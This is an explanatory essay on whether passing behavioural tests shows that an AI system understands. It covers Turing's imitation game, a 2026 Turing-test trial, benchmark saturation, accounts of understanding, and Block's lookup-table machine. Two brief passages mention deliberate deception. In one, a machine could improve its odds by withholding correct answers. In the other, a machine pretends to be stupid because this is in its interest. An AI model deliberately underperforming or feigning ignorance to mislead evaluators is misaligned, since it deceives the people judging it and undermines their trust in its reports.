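# Does passing every test show that an AI system understands?

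## What the question asks

A large language model is a program that learns from very large amounts of text to predict what comes next. Its developers usually train it further to answer questions and carry out tasks. These models now pass many of the tests that people once proposed as signs of understanding. They hold conversations that strangers take for human ones, pass professional examinations and solve very hard problems in mathematics. People disagree about what this shows. Some hold that a system understands if it answers well enough, and that no further question remains. Others want to know how the system produces its answers, doubt that answers could ever settle the matter, or think that current tests are too weak.

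### The imitation game

The argument usually starts from *Computing Machinery and Intelligence*, a paper by the British mathematician Alan Turing (1950). The paper opens with the question of whether machines can think. Turing thought that answering this question from the ordinary meanings of "machine" and "think" would amount to taking an opinion poll, which he considered absurd, so within a paragraph he replaced it with a game.

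In Turing's original game, a man and a woman sit apart from an interrogator, who types questions to both and tries to tell which is which. The man tries to mislead the interrogator, and the woman tries to help. Then a machine takes the man's place, and Turing asks whether the interrogator will go wrong as often as before. The questions can cover almost anything, and because the conversation is typed, the interrogator can't judge by voice or appearance. Later researchers mostly set one person against one machine and ask the interrogator to pick out the person, which is what "the Turing test" now usually means.

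"Computing Machinery and Intelligence" is about thinking, but it connects the imitation game to understanding. Turing pointed out that examiners already play a two-person version when they use an oral examination to find out whether a student understands something or has learnt it "parrot fashion". In his example, a machine has written a sonnet that compares someone to a summer's day. The examiner asks whether "a spring day" would do as well, and the machine replies that it wouldn't scan. The examiner then suggests "a winter's day", which would scan, and the machine answers that nobody wants to be compared to one. The method's strength lies in these follow-up questions, which a recording of a sonnet could not answer.

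Turing also predicted that in about fifty years, computers would play so well that an average interrogator would have no more than a 70% chance of choosing correctly after five minutes.

### A trial with current models

In *Large language models pass a standard three-party Turing test*, Jones and Bergen (2026) ran the game with 126 undergraduates at the University of California San Diego and 158 people from Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in research. Each participant played eight rounds, four as interrogator and four as the human witness. The interrogator saw two chat windows side by side, one with a person and one with a machine, and had five minutes to chat with both before deciding which was human. The analysis covers 1,023 games, with a median of eight messages per game.

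OpenAI's GPT-4.5 did best. Interrogators picked it as the human, over the actual human, in 73% of its games. Meta's LLaMa-3.1-405B reached 56%, about level with the people it played against. Both models had instructions to play a young introvert who knows internet culture and uses slang. Without this persona, GPT-4.5 fell to 36% and LLaMa to 38%. ELIZA, a rule-based chatbot from the 1960s, scored 23%. Jones and Bergen had included it to check that interrogators could spot a weak machine, and mostly they could.

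Even without a character, GPT-4.5 met the standard of Turing's forecast, since interrogators identified the human in only 64% of its games. Jones and Bergen set a stricter standard, that interrogators do no better than chance. To address the complaint that five minutes is too short, they also ran 396 games of fifteen minutes each, in which GPT-5 won 59% of its games, LLaMa 56% and ELIZA 17%. They left games of an hour or more to later work, along with tests using interrogators who are experts in AI or psychology, who practise with feedback or who have money at stake.

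Still, a pass of this kind is thin evidence of understanding. Interrogators made small talk in 61% of games and tested knowledge or reasoning in only 12%, so few of them examined the witness as Turing's examiner examined the poet. They cited linguistic style most often when explaining their verdicts. One of the reasons that best predicted a correct verdict was that the witness had *not* known something, so a machine could improve its chances by withholding correct answers. Jones and Bergen deny that simple tricks explain the result, because each game sets the machine against a real person, and to pass it has to seem more human than half of the people it meets. That is a fair answer to the charge that the interrogators were merely gullible, but it defends the test as a measure of humanlikeness, which is what the two researchers suggest it measures.

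Most testing of language models relies instead on benchmarks, fixed sets of tasks with a scoring rule that let researchers compare systems. Benchmarks become less useful over time. *When AI Benchmarks Plateau* (Akhtar, Reuel and colleagues, 2026) examined 60 widely used benchmarks and found 29 highly saturated, meaning that the best models scored so close together that noise could account for the differences. Stanford HAI's *Technical Performance* (2026), a chapter of its yearly report on AI, notes that tests meant to stay hard for years now last months. OpenAI's announcement *GPT-6 Astra* (September 2026) reports that the model scored 98% on the hardest tier of FrontierMath, a mathematics benchmark. Saturation may mean that models have mastered a task, but Akhtar and colleagues point out that it may also mean the benchmark is no longer precise enough to tell strong models apart.

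### A system and a target

"Does it understand?" is an incomplete question because it leaves out what is to be understood. In *Machine understanding*, a 2026 review that draws on philosophy, cognitive science and computer science, Chen, Grimm and colleagues ask whether a system S understands a target T, such as English grammar, falling bodies or another person's beliefs. A system can understand one of these without the others, and can understand a target more or less well.

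The system needs defining with the same care. "GPT-4.5" might mean the trained model alone, the model with a search engine and other tools, or the model together with the person who writes its instructions. In the San Diego trial, Jones and Bergen chose their slangy introvert after trying five prompts, and the choice roughly doubled GPT-4.5's success rate. Bergen remarks in UC San Diego's *AI Can Seem More Human Than Real Humans* that the models can appear humanlike but may be worse at working out what that would take. So perhaps some of the understanding of how strangers expect each other to chat came from the researchers. They still count the result as a pass, because every program needs instructions from somebody and further training could have built the character in. That seems right, but the 36% GPT-4.5 scored without the character is arguably the better figure for what it understood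 by itself.

### Two programs and a falling object

Even when S and T are clear, two people can agree on all the results and still disagree about whether the system understands. Chen and colleagues illustrate this with two imaginary programs that predict how far an object falls in a given number of seconds.

LOOK-UP contains a lookup table, a stored list of inputs with a ready answer for each. Somebody measured how far an object had fallen after one second, two seconds and so on, and entered the results. When the input is two seconds, LOOK-UP returns the entry for two seconds and works nothing out. EQUATION contains no measurements. It computes

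d = 0.5gt²

where d is the distance, t the time and g the acceleration due to gravity, about 9.8 metres per second squared. For two seconds that gives 0.5 × 9.8 × 4, or 19.6 metres.

On the same assessment, LOOK-UP gets 83% of the answers right and EQUATION gets 76%. The formula can score lower because it ignores air resistance, which slowed the real objects and so affected LOOK-UP's measurements.

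Chen and colleagues describe two scientists who might disagree about which program understands falling objects better. Dr Benchmark might choose LOOK-UP, reasoning that performance is at least part of understanding. Dr Decode chooses EQUATION for its internal structure, because the formula states how distance depends on time, while the table at best implies it. Neither scientist is mistaken about the scores or how the programs work, and running the assessment again would not resolve their disagreement.

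Dr Decode treats a test score as evidence that a system understands, while Dr Benchmark thinks the score is part of what understanding is. A fever, for example, is evidence of an infection, but the infection itself is a germ multiplying in the body, and a patient can have either without the other.

How to interpret a surprising pass depends on whether test scores are only evidence of understanding or are what understanding consists in. If they are only evidence, a lookup table can score highly without paradox, and the task is to explain how a system could pass the test without understanding its target. If understanding consists in scoring highly, the table understands, so there is no pass without understanding to explain.

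### Four kinds of account

Dr Decode holds what Chen and colleagues call a model-based account, on which understanding consists in what a system has inside it, such as a representation that preserves the structure of the target. ("Model" here means an internal model of something, not a language model.) On this account, EQUATION has the stronger claim to understanding, and would have it even over a range where both programs gave identical answers. Defenders of such an account have to say which internal features count. They also have to deal with the case of a student who commonly misapplies Newton's law of gravitation, even though a future scan shows that the student's brain encodes it. Most of us would hesitate to say that this student understands the law.

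That hesitation favours ability-based accounts, on which understanding consists in what a system can do. They leave open which abilities matter, and philosophers have proposed making predictions, solving problems, and saying what would have happened if things had been different. A person who counts only the original assessment has to prefer LOOK-UP. But if the input is 2.5 seconds and the table has no such entry, EQUATION returns 30.6 metres and LOOK-UP fails. Researchers use the term "generalisation" for correct performance on cases unlike those a system was trained on, and a person who counts generalisation can prefer EQUATION without looking inside it. The difficulty for ability-based accounts is inferring what a system can do from what it has done. If EQUATION predicts well in a vacuum, it may understand falling objects in general or only falling objects in a vacuum, and testing its prediction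 for a feather dropped in a room would help to decide.

The imitation game, if extended from intelligence to understanding, treats understanding as an ability. Konigsberg (2026), in *Beyond Behavior*, interprets Turing's change of question as a decision to count only behaviour as evidence. Under that rule, two systems with the same outputs get the same verdict, however they produce those outputs. LOOK-UP and EQUATION would therefore get the same verdict over the range where their answers agree.

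One can combine the two core accounts or add requirements to either. Some people add a causal history. Chen and colleagues imagine an AI therapist that has come to know a patient, Alex, over many conversations. It has never met a second Alex, who is so similar that conversations with her would have left the program in exactly the same state. If it seems right that the program understands only the Alex it has met, the explanation has to be its past contact with her, because its internal state and abilities would be the same in either case. This standard counts somewhat in LOOK-UP's favour, since its numbers came from real falls, but they connect it to those objects in those conditions and hardly to gravity in general.

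Others say that understanding also requires experience. Chen and colleagues quote the philosopher Stephen Turner on a mother who tells her 13-year-old daughter that she does not know what love is. The mother means that the girl hasn't experienced love, not that she misuses the word. The requirement seems out of place for understanding falling bodies, and it doesn't readily settle whether the two programs understand. Even for love, experience might be the only way to acquire understanding without being part of that understanding. Trott, in *How could we know if Large Language Models understand language?*, an essay from the period of GPT-3, argues for separating language understanding from sentience, because research on understanding will stall if it has to wait for an answer about sentience. That seems a sound default, though anyone who thinks that understanding a particular subject requires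 experience can still argue for it.

### What "every test" can mean

In this question, "test" means a behavioural test, which scores only what a system says or does. People use "every test" to mean three quite different things.

"Every test" can mean every test available today. That list is finite, and developers can train a model with it in mind. A model might pass every test on it without understanding, because the questions appeared in its training text or because a shortcut works on a benchmark. LOOK-UP could pass every available test of falling objects if the examiners only used whole numbers of seconds. Trott asks whether one task or five would be enough to credit a model with an ability, and suspects that many answers will feel arbitrary. Models had not passed every available test when Stanford HAI compiled its 2026 report. One had reached a gold-medal score at the International Mathematical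 Olympiad, but the best model on a test of reading analogue clocks was right 50.6% of the time, compared with 90.1% for people.

"Passing every test" can also mean passing every test that anyone could devise. Examiners can then write new questions after the model is finished, follow up on its answers, and test for any other explanation of its success that they suspect. LOOK-UP fails as soon as someone asks about 2.5 seconds. Turing asked a similarly broad question about machines: whether any imaginable computer would do well in the game, rather than whether the computers of 1950 would. Nobody can watch a system pass every possible test. At best, we can watch it pass many tests set by capable people who want it to fail, and infer that it would pass the others.

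"Every test" can also mean every possible test, including questions that will never occur to anyone. No laboratory could report such a result, but philosophers imagine it to see whether any doubt about understanding remains once there is no doubt about behaviour. The philosopher Ned Block imagined a machine that would answer well by looking up stored replies, and Konigsberg takes the case to show that any purely behavioural criterion will be met by some system that no one would call intelligent. Doubts about Block's machine concern what understanding consists in, so another test would not settle them. Someone who doubts today's benchmark scores may accept an ability-based account of understanding and only want better evidence of the ability.

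"It passes every test and still doesn't understand" can therefore be a modest complaint about benchmarks or a strong thesis about minds, and an argument for one does not necessarily support the other. Block's machine gives no reason to think that GPT-6 Astra works from a table. Finding a flaw in FrontierMath would not weaken the view that a system with all the right abilities understands.

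## The view that passing is enough

People who think that passing is enough usually start from how we judge one another. A teacher decides whether a pupil understands fractions from the pupil's answers and written working, without being able to observe the pupil's thoughts directly. People who hold this view argue that the same kind of evidence should be enough for a machine.

### Other minds

Turing defended this view in reply to the neurosurgeon Geoffrey Jefferson, who had said in a 1949 lecture that no machine would equal a brain until it could write a sonnet because of thoughts and emotions it felt, and know that it had written it. Turing answered that, on the most extreme version of Jefferson's view, the only way to be sure that a machine thinks is to be the machine. By the same reasoning, the only way to be sure that another person thinks is to be that person, so each of us should doubt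 that anyone else thinks. Philosophers call this position solipsism. Turing remarked that we usually follow "the polite convention that everyone thinks" instead.

This reply includes Turing's imaginary oral examination on the sonnet. After the machine says that nobody wants to be compared to a winter's day, the examiner points out that Christmas is a winter's day and that Dickens's Mr Pickwick would hardly mind the comparison. The machine replies that "a winter's day" means a typical one, rather than a special one like Christmas. Turing thought that if a machine could keep answering like this, Jefferson would no longer dismiss it as an easy contrivance.

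This is an argument about consistency. Someone who credits their neighbours with thoughts because of how they talk must also count talk as evidence when a machine produces it. It doesn't follow that talk is equally good evidence in both cases, or that thinking consists in talking well, and Turing didn't need either claim. He called the question of whether machines can think "too meaningless to deserve discussion", and expected that by the end of the century people would speak of thinking machines without expecting to be contradicted. Rapaport (2026), in *Has AI Succeeded?*, concludes that Turing would have said only that language models pass. The view that whatever passes also understands is a stronger claim.

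### A short test that is hard to fake

Daniel Dennett, an American philosopher of mind, gave a reason for trusting the Turing test in his 1985 chapter "Can Machines Think?". *Turing Tests* (Firschein, 1986), a post to an early internet newsgroup on AI, quotes his view that Turing offered the test as "a philosophical conversation-stopper", in the spirit of "Put up or shut up!", and meant it to satisfy the sternest sceptic.

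The view draws its strength from the interrogator's freedom to ask about anything. Suppose the interrogator types, "My brother-in-law has offered to repay me for the funeral in lottery tickets. Should I be offended?" Nobody has a stock reply to that. A good answer takes some grasp of debts, of what a lottery ticket is worth, of families and of how people behave after a death, and the next question can be about something else. *Daniel Dennett, Brainchildren* (2010), a reader's review of Dennett's essays, says that so much else goes into an intelligent conversation that nothing could sound intelligent without being intelligent. The idea is older than computers. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Turing Test* finds a version of it in René Descartes, who held that anything able to give a fitting answer to whatever people said to it could not be a machine.

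A short test can therefore stand in for a very long one. Dennett compared it with a test for being a great city. A visitor with one day can't survey a whole city, but can check for a few things, such as a resident symphony orchestra, that a place seldom has unless it has a great deal else. If people in a small town knew what the visitor would check, they could hire the musicians and pass. The defence depends on this sort of cheating being much harder in open conversation, where nobody knows the questions in advance.

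Many readers took Turing's test to be an expression of behaviourism, the doctrine that a mental state is nothing more than behaviour. Dennett's later essay *Turing's Brainchild* calls the test "just scientific" instead, because thinking, whatever it is, should have observable effects. The essay compares the test to the net on a basketball hoop. A ball that drops through the hoop scores with or without a net, but the net settles any argument about whether it went through. So Dennett treats a pass as evidence of thought, though evidence so strong that it would be perverse to reject it.

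How good a test is depends on who asks the questions. In *Peeking behind the screen*, French thought that a rigorous examiner could ask questions that draw on the associations people build up over a lifetime, such as how well "Mudge" would do as the name of a perfume. He held that no computer could pass such an examination unless it had experienced the world as people do, and that any machine that did pass would be intelligent. The first claim now looks weaker than the second, because a model trained on the writing of millions of people might learn these associations without having had the experiences itself.

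Rapaport, following Dennett, distinguishes "friendly conversation" from "aggressive probing", and the San Diego interrogators mostly kept to the former. According to Firschein, Dennett concluded in 1985 that the unrestricted test was "plenty strong if well used" but that weakened versions of it were everywhere. Rapaport notes that Turing himself set a less demanding test, specifying an average interrogator in 1950 and, two years later, a jury who "should not be expert about machines". GPT-4.5 passed something closer to Turing's version than to the harder one that Dennett's defence requires.

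### Using a word

Another argument for the view comes from the Austrian philosopher Ludwig Wittgenstein, who tied the meaning of a word to its use. *Meaning as Use, Application, Employment, Purpose, Usefulness* (Ruy J.G.B., 2025) traces this association from Wittgenstein's earliest writings to his last. Applied to understanding, the claim is that understanding a word means being able to use it.

Someone who understands "borrow" asks to borrow a ladder, brings it back, and can see why asking to borrow a tissue is slightly funny. If a person could do none of this but had a warm feeling of comprehension whenever the word came up, it is hard to say what they would understand. The feeling seems to add nothing to understanding, whether or not the person can use the word. On this view, understanding a word consists in using it correctly, whereas for Dennett correct use would be a sign of something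 further.

*Large language models have learned to use language* (Lupyan, 2025) applies the idea to current models. Some linguists had argued that models lack the principles of linguistic structure because the models could not draw a correct tree diagram of "The doctor the nurse the hospital had hired met John". Lupyan, a psychologist, replies that his five-year-old can't draw one either but is a highly competent speaker. "What counts is use!" he writes. People use language to work out what others are thinking, coordinate plans and persuade each other, and he thinks we should judge a model by whether it can do the same.

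One of Lupyan's own observations raises a difficulty for this standard. A "base model", which has learnt to predict text but has had no further training, holds enormous latent knowledge of language and the world, yet it is a poor conversationalist. The public ignored GPT-3 but was amazed by ChatGPT, a version of GPT-3 with further training. If understanding is use, either a relatively small amount of extra training created the understanding, or the ability was already there and the training only drew it out. The second explanation seems better, but it means that a system can have the ability and still perform badly. Even someone who equates understanding with use therefore has to distinguish it from performance on a given day.

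In *Asymmetric Communication* (2026), Fenoglio, a computer scientist at University College London, uses Wittgenstein to argue against the defence. For Wittgenstein, using a word is a move in a "language game", a shared practice in which moves can be right or wrong. Fenoglio argues that when a person talks to a language model, only the person holds the exchange to a standard. The person decides whether the output is correct, answers for what happens if it is wrong, and determines whether it counts for anything. A speaker in the game makes commitments that others can challenge, and suffers the consequences when those commitments turn out to be empty. Fenoglio thinks that no behaviour, however capable, could show that a machine has the standing of a speaker, though future institutions might conceivably grant it.

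Fenoglio is right that "use" never meant just producing the right words, but it is strange to make accountability part of understanding. A prisoner still understands his jailers' orders when they have stripped him of every right and won't listen to a word he says. Others can take away a person's standing overnight without taking away their grasp of English. Fenoglio treats the question of whether models understand as secondary, and the argument does more to show who is responsible for a model's output than to show that the model doesn't understand it.

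### The argument in *Nature*

The most prominent recent case for judging by performance is a 2026 comment in *Nature* by Eddy Keming Chen, Mikhail Belkin, Leon Bergen and David Danks, whose fields include philosophy, machine learning, linguistics and data science. (Leon Bergen is not the Bergen who ran the San Diego trial.) The comment, *Does AI already have human-level intelligence?*, argues that it does.

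They informally define general intelligence as the ability to do almost all the cognitive tasks that a person can do, and they assume that people have it. *Is Artificial General Intelligence Here?*, a report on the philosophy news site Daily Nous, quotes them as saying that there is no "bright line" test for general intelligence, but that we can recognise clear cases without one. People clearly have it, and a pocket calculator clearly lacks it, however well it calculates.

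Next they reject requirements that people don't meet either. Erika Johnson reports for UC San Diego that, in their view, a generally intelligent system need not be perfect, master every field, work the way a human brain does or outperform humans. Chen complains that the debate often confuses general intelligence with superintelligence. People have general intelligence without knowing everything, so it can't require knowing everything.

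When we assess other people, they write, we "infer it from behaviour, conversation and problem-solving" and don't try to look inside their heads. No single test is decisive for a person, and evidence accumulates over many. They think machines should be judged by the same standard.

They sort that evidence into tiers. The lowest, which they call Turing-test level, covers basic literacy and adequate conversation. The expert tier requires gold-medal performance at olympiads, PhD-level problem solving in several fields, and competent creative and practical reasoning. The top tier consists of revolutionary scientific breakthroughs, which very few people ever make. In February 2026 they judged that the leading language models had reached the first two tiers, and pointed out that we credit individual people with general intelligence on much weaker evidence.

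The last step is an inference to the best explanation, which means accepting a hypothesis because it accounts for the evidence better than its rivals do. A model might do well on one exam because it had seen the questions, and its chat might be lively because of a well-chosen persona. But general intelligence would explain every result in the two tiers of evidence, and it is harder to find a separate explanation for each one.

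They also answer several objections. Models make things up, but they reply that people also have false memories and assert them with confidence. Models lack bodies, but Stephen Hawking dealt with the world almost entirely through text and synthesised speech. Models wait for instructions, but so did the Oracle of Delphi. Some of these replies are too quick. Hawking had a body, and he had lived in it for many years before he needed the synthesiser. Daniel Story, commenting at Daily Nous, also points out that the four define general intelligence by the tasks that humans can do, then call it an anthropocentric bias to include tasks that need a body.

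### From intelligence to understanding

Even if the argument works, its conclusion is about intelligence rather than understanding. *Turing cycles* (2026), a philosopher's blog post about the comment, calls human-level intelligence a "complicated grab bag of abilities" and suggests that the answer to the question in the comment's title is yes in one sense and no in another. Understanding is easier to pin down in this respect because one can name what is being understood. The method carries over well, since one can choose a target, collect varied evidence of performance on it, and see which explanation fits. But the evidence has to be about that target, so a gold medal in mathematics is good evidence that a system understands mathematics but poor evidence that it understands grief.

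Chen, Belkin and colleagues' tolerance of gaps in knowledge suits judgments of intelligence better than judgments of understanding. In the discussion at Leiter Reports' *Do LLMs already have human-level intelligence?* (2026), the legal philosopher Brian Leiter, who runs the blog, says that language models decide cases more like law students than like judges. Judges' written opinions give the legal grounds for a decision but leave out the political or economic considerations that sometimes drove it, so training on the opinions doesn't expose a model to those considerations. Another participant replies that this would show ignorance, not a lack of intelligence. That seems a fair reply about intelligence, since a brilliant newcomer could be ignorant of the same thing. But it doesn't show that the model understands how courts decide cases, because that requires knowing what influences judges.

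In the comment, Chen, Belkin and colleagues do discuss understanding directly when they respond to the objection that language models lack world models. Dr Decode would expect a world model to be an internal representation that preserves the structure of some part of the world, but they require only the ability to predict what would happen if circumstances differed. That amounts to an ability-based account of understanding. A reader who sides with Dr Decode will not accept that account, but can still accept the rest of the argument as an inference from good performance to the structure that probably produces it.

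### Whether the same standard is fair

Replying in the comments at Daily Nous, the philosopher of physics Tim Maudlin denies that it is a bias to treat people and machines differently. He argues that each of us starts from our own case and credits others with intelligence when we have good reason to think that they are doing something similar to what we do, in a similar way. Whether the speaker is human is relevant to this, and so is whether that human has a phone to hand. An inference to the best explanation has to take account of everything we know, including how the speaker came to exist. If a silicon-based alien and a present-day computer produced the same conversation, Maudlin would be more willing to credit the alien with intelligence, because it would presumably have evolved somewhat as we did.

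He uses fruit as an analogy. In a grocery store, a glance is enough to tell that an apple grew on a tree. But a shopper who learns that many people have spent a long time making imitation fruit, and that some of it may be on the shelf, should stop trusting a glance.

This answers Turing's reply to Jefferson rather well. We have more evidence about our neighbours than their conversation, because they have the same kind of brain as we do and had the same kind of childhood. So a person can refuse to trust a machine's talk alone without being committed to solipsism.

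A defender of the single standard can accept all of that and reply that the apple's origin matters because it makes a rival explanation likely, namely that the apple is wax. If the shopper cuts it open and finds that it is juicy and tastes of apple, the news about the wax workshop is no longer much reason for doubt. By the same reasoning, a system's origin matters when it suggests a way the system could pass without understanding, and it matters less as better tests rule that out.

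Maudlin's example is whether an item *was grown*. That depends on its past, so a perfect copy from a laboratory would still be a fake. The defender's answer succeeds if understanding is instead like sweetness, which is a property of the item itself and is better judged by a bite than by any amount of history. But if understanding requires a certain causal history, no test of behavior could be enough. Maudlin also gives a separate reason. When another commenter asked whether any output could ever be good enough on its own, he said no, because a vast lookup table could produce the same output. This is a point about what intelligence is, and the fruit argument doesn't depend on it.

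In *AI and the human mind*, a letter to *Nature*, Vannacci (2026) makes another objection to the comparison. Chen, Belkin and colleagues, he writes, treat people and models as black boxes and compare their outputs. He argues that we drew our concept of intelligence from people and have no alternative explanation of their behaviour, but we do have one for language models, because engineers built them and we know their operating principle, the statistical optimisation of token prediction. (A token is a word or a piece of one.) Vannacci thinks this principle is enough to explain what the models do without appealing to understanding. To establish general intelligence in a machine, he would want evidence that its known mechanism can't fully explain its behaviour.

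Neither a machine nor a person could supply that evidence. According to Rapaport, one can say that human cognition is nothing but neurons firing, just as one can say that a model's output is nothing but statistical prediction. If neuroscientists one day traced every word of a physics lecture to its causes in the lecturer's brain, they would not have shown that the lecturer didn't understand physics. A full account of the mechanism is compatible with understanding, and might even explain how the understanding works.

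"Token prediction" also explains less than it seems to. It describes what the training rewards and the form of the output. LOOK-UP and EQUATION both predict how far an object falls, but in completely different ways. Leon Bergen told Johnson that researchers have built highly capable systems but "do not understand why we were successful". A participant at Leiter Reports adds that developers now also train models on problems with checkable answers, which lets them practise talking themselves through many new problems, and that text completion is a poor explanation of the results. Vannacci concedes that the steps behind a particular output are hard to retrace, and we would need to know those steps to say whether the model worked something out.

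Vannacci is right, however, that we know a good deal about what developers train these systems to do, and that we should use this knowledge. *The flawed Turing test*, an essay written before language models could pass, predicted that the first machines to succeed would be built entirely to pass the test. A pass by a machine whose makers had never heard of the test would have been far more impressive. Language models fall in between. Nobody built them mainly to win the imitation game, but imitating human writing is very close to what their first stage of training rewards. That is a good reason to discount a humanlike chat as evidence of understanding, but less of a reason to discount the solution to a mathematics problem that someone wrote last week.

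### One test, two sets of odds

A small calculation shows how one standard can give different verdicts. Take a written test of some subject, and suppose that anyone or anything that understands the subject always passes. Before the test, suppose the odds are even that a given candidate understands. The rule for updating on a pass is

odds after = odds before × (chance of a pass with understanding ÷ chance of a pass without it)

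Suppose a person who doesn't understand the subject would pass 1 time in 100. Then a pass multiplies the odds of understanding by 1 ÷ 0.01, to 100 to 1, a probability of about 99%. Suppose a machine that doesn't understand would pass 1 time in 2, perhaps because it has read so many old papers. Then a pass multiplies the odds by only 1 ÷ 0.5, to 2 to 1, a probability of about 67%.

It may be easier to see with whole candidates, 200 of each sort, half of whom understand:

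| | Pass with understanding | Pass without understanding | Odds after a pass |
|---|---|---|---|
| 200 people | 100 | 1 | 100 to 1 |
| 200 machines | 100 | 50 | 2 to 1 |

The person and the machine took the same test, and the examiner applied the same rule to both. If the examiner requires odds of at least 20 to 1 before crediting anyone with understanding, the person qualifies and the machine doesn't. This isn't a double standard, because the same pass is weaker evidence when it comes from the machine. The examiner can therefore use a single standard, as Chen, Belkin and colleagues want, and still consider everything we know, as Maudlin insists, by using that knowledge to set the odds.

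All of those numbers are invented and open to dispute. The 1 in 100 is too low if candidates can buy last year's paper or keep a phone under the desk. An examiner could check it by giving the test to people who have never studied the subject. The 1 in 2 is harder to check because that requires machines that everyone agrees don't understand. ELIZA is one, but a more capable program might pass far more often and understand no better. An examiner can still remove a particular way of passing. If the machine had a 1 in 2 chance only because it had seen similar questions, new ones might lower that to 1 in 20, and then a pass would give 20 to 1.

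The assumption that those who understand always pass matters less. If they pass only 8 times in 10, the odds fall to 80 to 1 and 1.6 to 1. The starting odds matter more. Someone who starts at 10 to 1 against any machine understanding the subject will still be at 5 to 1 against after the first pass, but would need a reason for starting there. That reason can't simply be that the system is a machine, because that would assume the conclusion.

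Vannacci's position can also be expressed in this calculation. If the known mechanism would produce a pass whether or not the machine understood, the chance of a pass is 1 either way, so a pass doesn't change the odds that the machine understands. But anyone who argues this has to show that the mechanism would produce a pass without understanding on the test in question. Knowing that a model predicts tokens isn't enough to show this, because the model predicts tokens whether or not it understands.

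The calculation also assumes that a candidate can pass without understanding. Someone who equates understanding with an ability can accept this for a single test, since a candidate may pass it by luck or memory and lack the ability. But they must put the chance of passing every possible test without understanding at zero, for people and machines alike, so how a machine came to pass them all no longer matters.

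## The view that it matters how the answers are produced

Anyone who equates understanding with an ability has to hold that anything that could pass every possible test understands. Ned Block set out to describe something that could pass them all without understanding. In *Psychologism and Behaviorism*, Block (1981) defended "psychologism", the view that whether behaviour is intelligent depends on the processing that produces it. On this view, two systems could behave identically, whatever anyone said to them, even though one was fully intelligent and the other not at all. The lookup table that Maudlin mentioned at Daily Nous is an example of the same kind.

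Block was writing about intelligence, by which he meant having thought or reason at all, rather than being cleverer than somebody else. His argument applies to understanding with little change, and one of his own examples is about understanding. Someone who knows only English could memorise sensible replies in Chinese and give them without understanding any of them.

### Repairing the criterion

Block began by making the opposing view as strong as he could. Its crudest version defines intelligence as passing the Turing test, so the test cannot be wrong. Under that definition, it would be absurd to ask whether a machine had passed by a fluke, or whether an intelligent machine had failed because of a loose wire.

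So he replaced passing the test with a *disposition* to pass it. A glass can be brittle without ever breaking, and a system can be disposed to pass the test but still fail it on a particular occasion. A test result is then fallible evidence of whether the system has the disposition.

Next Block removed the judge from the test. Some judges might reject an intelligent machine because its style seems mechanical, and others might accept a stupid one. Joseph Weizenbaum's secretary asked him to leave the room so that she could talk privately to ELIZA, the program he had written. Block thought it silly to make the nature of thought depend on how gullible people are. He instead required a machine to be able to give "sensible" replies to anything an interrogator might type, including questions that nobody actually asks. He doubted that anyone could define "sensible" without assuming the point at issue,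 but he let behaviourists use the word for the sake of argument.

Intelligent beings don't always act intelligently. A paralysed person may think clearly but be unable to answer, and a machine might pretend to be stupid because it believes this is in its interest. Block therefore replaced the disposition in his definition with a *capacity*, which a system can have even when illness or its own motives prevent it from using it. His final definition of conversational intelligence is the capacity to reply sensibly to any sequence of remarks.

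This definition is hard to attack. An actor can pretend to be in pain without feeling any, which is one reason philosophers had given up defining pain by behaviour. But pretending perfectly to be intelligent would seem to take intelligence.

### Aunt Bertha's table

Block's machine is meant to do that. There are only so many words, and people can type only so many in an hour, so the number of different hour-long conversations is finite. Most of them are nonsense, so Block imagines a large team of programmers, with plenty of time and "a very large grant", who pick out every conversation in which one party always replies sensibly. To keep the replies consistent, they might write what his Aunt Bertha would say if her nephew sat her down at a teletype and asked her to answer silly questions.

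The machine stores the whole list. Suppose the interrogator types "Do you garden?" The machine finds all the stored conversations that begin with that line, picks one at random and types its second line, "Only tomatoes." When the interrogator asks why, the machine finds the conversations that begin with those three lines, picks one and types the fourth. It continues like this for an hour. Block also describes a version that stores the conversations as a branching tree, with a single reply for each thing the interrogator might say at each point, which avoids a lot of repetition.

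Claude Shannon and John McCarthy had sketched a similar machine in 1956, as the Harvard computer scientist Stuart Shieber points out in *Does the Turing Test Demonstrate Intelligence or Not?* (2006). Block worked out what follows from it. The machine can reply sensibly to whatever anyone types, so it has the capacity in the definition. Yet according to Block it "has the intelligence of a toaster". If it makes a clever pun, one of the programmers thought of that pun as a reply to exactly that conversation and put it on the list. Block concludes that the capacity isn't sufficient for intelligence, and that how a system produces its behaviour matters too.

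Programmers could build such a machine for a test of any fixed length, not just an hour. The same method could also work for a robot that sees and acts instead of typing. If the robot's eyes took in the world as pictures made of black and white dots, it could receive only a finite number of pictures in a given time. A table could then list what the robot should do after every possible series of pictures.

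Block rejects the objection that every computer program owes its intelligence to its programmers. If engineers give a machine general ways of learning and solving problems, he argues, it will come up with answers that none of them thought of. Those answers reflect the machine's own intelligence, just as our intelligence is our own even though our parents had a lot to do with it.

Block compares his machine to Jones, who plays brilliant chess against two grandmasters at once by copying each one's moves against the other. Once we find this out, we stop taking the games as evidence that Jones is any good. Block faults the machine because its processing is of the most elementary kind, though the comparison could suggest that he faults it for relying on other people's thinking. He adds in a footnote that the machine would be just as unintelligent if a cosmic accident had produced it and no programmers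 had ever existed. His view therefore differs from the view that understanding requires a certain causal history, since he would give the same verdict on two identical machines however they came about.

### Martians and other strangers

Block argues that psychologism need not be prejudiced against minds that work differently from ours. He imagines Martians whose behaviour is indistinguishable from ours. We trade with them, enjoy their films and publish in their journals. Psychologists from the two planets then discover that human and Martian minds work quite differently. Perhaps one species draws inferences directly from sentences of its language, while the other first translates them into a logical notation. Block says that it would be "crude human chauvinism" to conclude that the Martians weren't intelligent.

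His view doesn't require that. It excludes at least one way of producing intelligent-looking behaviour, but it doesn't imply that only one way is right. Similarly, a teacher who forbids copying in an examination hasn't told the pupils how to solve the problems.

People sometimes ask Block what he would say if it turned out that human brains work like his machine. He compares this to asking atheists to suppose that they are God. God would then exist, but that is no reason for them to give up atheism now. Block thinks psychology gives us ample evidence that people don't search lists of stored conversations.

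A more serious difficulty is that he says very little about what the machine lacks. He calls it "richness" of information processing, suggests that it may have something to do with applying abstract principles of learning and problem solving, and wishes he could say more. He replies to this objection that a definition of life that counted paper clips as alive would be wrong, and we could see this without a better definition. That is enough to refute a definition, but it doesn't let us judge systems that fall between the table and a person, such as language models.

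### How big the table would be

Suppose a conversation is 300 words long and there are 10 sensible choices for each word. That makes 10^300 possible conversations. The observable universe contains about 10^80 atoms, so even if every atom could store an entire conversation, a list of them all would need 10^220 universes.

A large language model has perhaps 10^12 parameters, the numbers that training sets. If each could hold a whole conversation, the model could store every conversation of 12 words.

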